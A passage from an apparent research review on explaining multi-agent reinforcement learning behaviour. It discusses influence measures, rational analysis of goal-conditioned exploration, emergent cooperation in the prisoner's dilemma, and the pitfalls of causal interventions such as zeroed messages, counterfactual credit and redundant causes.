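Shefin and colleagues also tested whether their measure of influence reflects a causal effect. They interfered with the same agent in the same way at two moments, one when the method rated its influence on a teammate as high and accelerating, and one when it did not. In Simple Spread, the teammate stayed unstable for longer after interference at the high-influence moment in 71 to 82% of comparisons, which is good evidence that the measure captures a real effect. In StarCraft II, the figures were only 54.5% and 59.7%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

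The same comparison for the team's reward gave 48 to 62%. The researchers argue that reward misses vulnerabilities that their measure detects. Alternatively, much of this instability may have done the team little harm.

The method assumes that each failure starts with one agent. That was true here because the researchers caused the failures, but when two robots with different conventions collide in a corridor, neither is the source of the failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that a failed attempt by a team of language models can have several plausible causes, depending on what the agents should have done instead.

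### Starting from the training objective

Rational analysis, a method from cognitive science, starts with the problem an agent faces and works out what a good solution would look like. For a trained agent, the problem is to maximise its training objective. The explanation of why agent 1 kept switching circles in MOHBA's coordination game was a simple example of this, because it relied on the payoffs.

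Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, combined rational analysis with interventions on a single agent. The agent has to reach a goal, such as a point in a four-room maze, and receives no reward along the way. It still explores efficiently. It learns a vector $\psi(s)$ for each state $s$, and the researchers showed mathematically that, under certain assumptions, it acts as if every state paid a reward of

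$$r(s) = \psi(s)^{\top}\psi(g)$$

where $g$ is the goal. At first, nearly every state's vector is similar to the goal's, so every place looks promising. Training makes states on unsuccessful paths less similar. If the goal's vector is (1, 0), a state might start near (0.9, 0.4), with a reward of 0.9, and drift to (0, 1), with a reward of 0. The agent then loses interest and tries somewhere else.

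The researchers tested this theory by changing the vectors. When they gave a patch of one room the same vector as the goal, the agent detoured to it, even in episodes when it also reached the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite vector, the agent avoided that room and found another route. They also moved the agent's starting point closer to the goal, and it headed for the nearest area whose vectors resembled the goal's, although there was a shorter path to the goal itself.

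A simplified version without a neural network explored in much the same way. But when Bastankhah and colleagues replaced the vectors with a table of separate similarity scores, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience. This suggests that efficient exploration depends on the shared vectors, not on the neural network. The evidence comes from small mazes and a disk-stacking puzzle, and they studied only tasks with a goal to reach.

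When several agents interact, the best solution for each depends on what the others do. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, took this into account when they studied the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Their agents played 100 rounds per episode, half the time against another learning agent and half against a random fixed strategy. The agents weren't told which kind of opponent they faced, and they learned to cooperate.

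The researchers proposed a chain of causes. Agents that don't know their opponent learn to adapt during an episode, so a clever opponent can pressure them into cooperating on unfair terms. When two agents both try this, they push each other towards cooperation. The researchers tested each step:

1. They trained an agent against fixed strategies only, and it learned to adapt to its opponent within an episode.
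2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to exploit it.
3. They trained two of these exploiters against each other, and both became more cooperative.

Over ten seeds each, agents that were told who their opponent was learned to defect, and so did agents that trained only against another learner. These results are strong evidence that uncertainty about the opponent matters. They are weaker evidence for the whole chain, because the researchers started the third step with agents they had already trained to exploit. In ordinary training, agents might learn to cooperate in another way.

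### What interventions can't show

Like editing activations, changing what agents observe can put them in situations they never encountered in training. If a researcher blocks a communication channel by setting every message to zero, the agents may fail because the zeros are unfamiliar, even if the messages were useless. Lowe and colleagues therefore advise against relying on this test. A better control is to swap in a real message from another episode, which looks familiar but has the wrong content.

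Retraining without the channel avoids this problem, but *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) notes that a channel also adds capacity to the network. Agents without a channel may do worse because their network is smaller, not because they can't communicate.

Changing one agent's action may also change what other agents do later. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) examines a simulated case in which an AI recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis and a clinician can overrule it. The treatment failed, but a different decision by the clinician at step 10 would have given it an 82% chance of success. The researchers then calculated the chance of success if the patient had still received the original treatment at that step, but the AI and the clinician had made the later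 decisions that the new treatment would have prompted. It was about 37%, so they attribute 45.6% of the effect to the later decisions and the rest to the treatment's effect on the patient.

Crediting the whole improvement to the new treatment would overlook those later decisions. But how much credit each gets depends on assumptions about how chance events would have turned out, and different causal models can fit the same recordings yet divide the credit differently.

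Finally, a behaviour can survive an intervention because it has more than one cause. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) recommends changing one factor at a time, treating that factor as the immediate cause if the behaviour disappears and ruling it out if the behaviour persists. Ruling it out can be a mistake when another cause is enough to produce the behaviour. For example, a capture-the-flag agent might return to its base when it sees an opponent carrying its flag or when the on-screen display shows that the flag is gone. If a researcher hides only one of these cues, the agent still returns because of the other. She would have to hide both to discover that the agent was responding to the theft.
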